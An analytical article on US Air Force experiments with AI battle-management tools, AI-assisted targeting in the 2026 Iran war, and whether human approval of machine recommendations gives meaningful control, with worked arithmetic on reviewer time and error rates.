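Each experiment covered one step of the battle manager's work. In April the tools had to identify which actions were possible, permitted and desirable against something on the map. In July they had to choose the best available weapon for a target. In September they had to build whole courses of action, which also specify routes, timing and support such as refuelling. Four companies took part in the first experiment and six in each of the others, along with a team of Air Force programmers. American battle managers tried the tools. Canadians joined them in April and September, and Britons in September.

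Most of the published results come from Deb Henley's public affairs releases for the Air Force. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) covers the April experiment. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives the July results, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the September results.

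| | April (DASH 1) | July (DASH 2) | September (DASH 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find possible actions | Match weapons to targets | Build courses of action |
| Speed | People with the tools decided seven times faster | Tools gave recommendations in under 10 seconds | Tools gave options in under a minute, people in about 19 minutes |
| Number of options | Three times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | No figure |
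| Validity | Errors on a par with people's | Accuracy on a par with people's | Best tool 97 percent, people 48 percent |

The April speed figure includes the time people took to decide, while the others measure only how fast the software produced options. In April the battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them, so practice may explain part of the gain.

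Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, qualified the July results. He told reporters that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's options would work. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of the software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, which makes them harder for a person to catch. Henley reports that one change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of its recommendations that were valid from 70 percent in the experiment to more than 90 percent.

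Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave much of the context for September's 97 percent figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the battle managers unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting warship, and put them under time pressure. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operations, and building courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

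The September simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of an invalid option in July stemmed from weather, so the 97 percent may not show how well the best tool would avoid such mistakes.

### Comparing options in the time available

Two of the July tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem and, if the problems were evenly spaced, about three minutes for each. A battle manager who looked at every option would have about 0.6 seconds per option.

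The AI tools ranked their options, so an air battle manager isn't expected to review every one. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a participant says that the software often gave reasons for its ranking too. But the ranking determines which options the manager has time to consider.

Suppose that a tool takes 8 seconds to produce its list, which leaves her 172 seconds, and that she needs 45 seconds (an invented figure) to check one option against the weather, the fuel and the rules of engagement. Suppose also that each option has a 70 percent chance of being valid, independent of the others, and that a check always finds any error.

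| What she does | Options checked | Time needed | Fits in 172 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first option | 0 | None | Yes, but about 6 of her 20 choices are invalid |
| Checks down the list until one is valid | 1.4 on average | 64 seconds on average | Usually |
| Compares the top three | 3 | 2 minutes 15 seconds | Yes |
| Compares ten | 10 | 7 minutes 30 seconds | No |
| Compares all 300 | 300 | 3 hours 45 minutes | No |

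She usually has time to find a plan that works, but not to check whether it is the best one. If she stops at the first valid option, she has checked the software's work but used its ranking to choose among the valid plans. She therefore has to know what the ranking left out, as the air traffic controller does with her list of manoeuvres.

Subtle errors make the result worse. If each check misses half of the invalid options, the share of her accepted plans that are invalid is

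(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5) ≈ 18 percent

or three to four in 20. At 97 percent validity the same careless checking would let through only about 1.5 percent. Better software therefore helps a great deal, provided that she keeps checking. Real errors would probably not be independent either. A tool that ignores cloud may recommend the same unsuitable weapon in its first five options.

Some options are hard to check because they lie outside the reviewer's training. The July scenario included satellites, warships and Army missile batteries. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the tools were useful for suggesting assets he would not have thought of, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He is therefore likely to have the most trouble judging suggestions that go beyond what he already knows.

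Presenting the options differently could reduce the work without removing any of them. Many of the 300 might be versions of the same plan with different timing or refuelling. If the display grouped them into six approaches, with the main risk of each on one line, she could compare the six at 20 seconds each and then check the best version of one approach. That would take 165 seconds, just inside the limit. However, the software could also group the plans badly and hide the best one.

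In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three steps in a follow-up experiment called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommended actions, a second matched weapons to them, and a third added the support each match needed. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each step were right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). A person who sees only the finished plan may find no problem with its fuel and timing and miss a mistake made in the first step.

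### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to DefenseScoop, he said the tools could cut processes that take hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that he gave a similar assurance in April.

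Cooper did not name the tools in the quoted remarks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites press reporting that Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to help identify targets. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude, a language model, and helped generate and prioritise targets. The public record does not establish how many targets began as software recommendations, or how long anyone spent reviewing them.

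The same commentary derives about 86 seconds per targeting decision from the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is the average interval between strikes, which doesn't show how carefully staff reviewed each target. Ten teams working in parallel would each have had over 14 minutes per strike, and staff may have reviewed many targets before the war began.

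On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. American military investigators said US forces had probably fired the missile, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval installation and was part of the compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to the news site see.mv, citing a New York Times report, a preliminary inquiry pointed to strike coordinates based on outdated intelligence.

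More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had helped select the school. Nobody has publicly established that AI played any part. If the reported explanation is right, the error was in the information about the location, which could mislead a person with or without software.

### The dispute over human approval

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, heard witnesses on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting can make it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

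Supporters argue that the tools give people more time for judgement. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, said that AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". A battle manager who no longer spends 16 minutes building three options can use that time to consider whether to attack at all. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another witness, pointed out that AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. The War on the Rocks commentary proposes an AI that searches for objections to every recommended target, but concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

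An opinion article in The Cipher Brief questions human review in some kinds of cyber defence. It argues that if reviewers redo the machine's work, they lose much of the benefit of using it, and if they don't, there is little reason to have them. Doubts about human approval can therefore support more automation as well as less.

The dilemma is too strict, because checking an answer can take much less time than producing it. A battle manager can reject an infrared weapon in seconds if the display shows the cloud cover next to it. But a clearer display can't settle some questions, such as whether a lawful strike would wreck secret ceasefire talks, an example from War on the Rocks.

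In the calculation above, checking all ten options takes about half of the 16 minutes that people needed to build three. This gives the battle manager about eight more minutes to think about each problem, unless her commander uses up the saved time by giving her twice as many problems.

The little evidence available suggests that teams use the time saved to take on more problems. Captain Adam Sochia, who took part in MASH, said that one tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. This is one officer's impression, but he described the benefit as extra taskings, not longer thought about each. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such savings also leave far fewer people to notice a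 mistake.

*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) reports a NATO working group's requirements for meaningful control. A person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. An official's statement that a human makes the final decision covers freedom of choice and perhaps the ability to affect the system. The dispute is mostly about time, understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour.

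Training may reduce automation bias and algorithm aversion. In a survey experiment in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identify a military target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. The cadets were less prone to both biases than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and their trust was better calibrated. But they were students filling in a questionnaire, and the time-pressure experiments give reason to doubt that good judgement in that setting carries over fully to officers who have to approve a strike while another is waiting.

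### What the public record does not measure

The DASH releases report the validity of the software's proposed options, but not how often people accepted valid options or rejected invalid ones, the two rates used in the experiments on automated planners. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the MASH data was still under way.

Human-factors researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory also collected workload data during DASH 2, but the release gives no figures. After a later experiment, the laboratory's Elizabeth Frost said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources, but the release on that experiment (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*) contains no workload scores either. The tools could well reduce the effort of building plans and increase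 the effort of comparing them.

The Air Force has also published no comparison of presentation formats. In DASH 1 it let each company choose its own format, so the tools differed in both display and algorithm. In MASH it gave all the tools a common interface, which would make a comparison fairly simple. Organisers could show the same options to some crews as a ranked list and to others in groups, and add a few options they knew to be invalid.

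Information from the war itself is scarcer. Feldstein asked the commission how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of thousands of strikes, and called for reviews of whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law does not currently require. The Pentagon may find this difficult. Its inspector general reported in May that the Pentagon had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for the data.

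An overall approval rate would be of little use even if the Pentagon published it. If a system recommends 1,000 targets and 970 are valid, staff who approve everything have a rate of 100 percent, and staff who reject only the 30 invalid targets have a rate of 97 percent. The rates differ by only three percentage points, but the first group has approved 30 strikes on the wrong targets.
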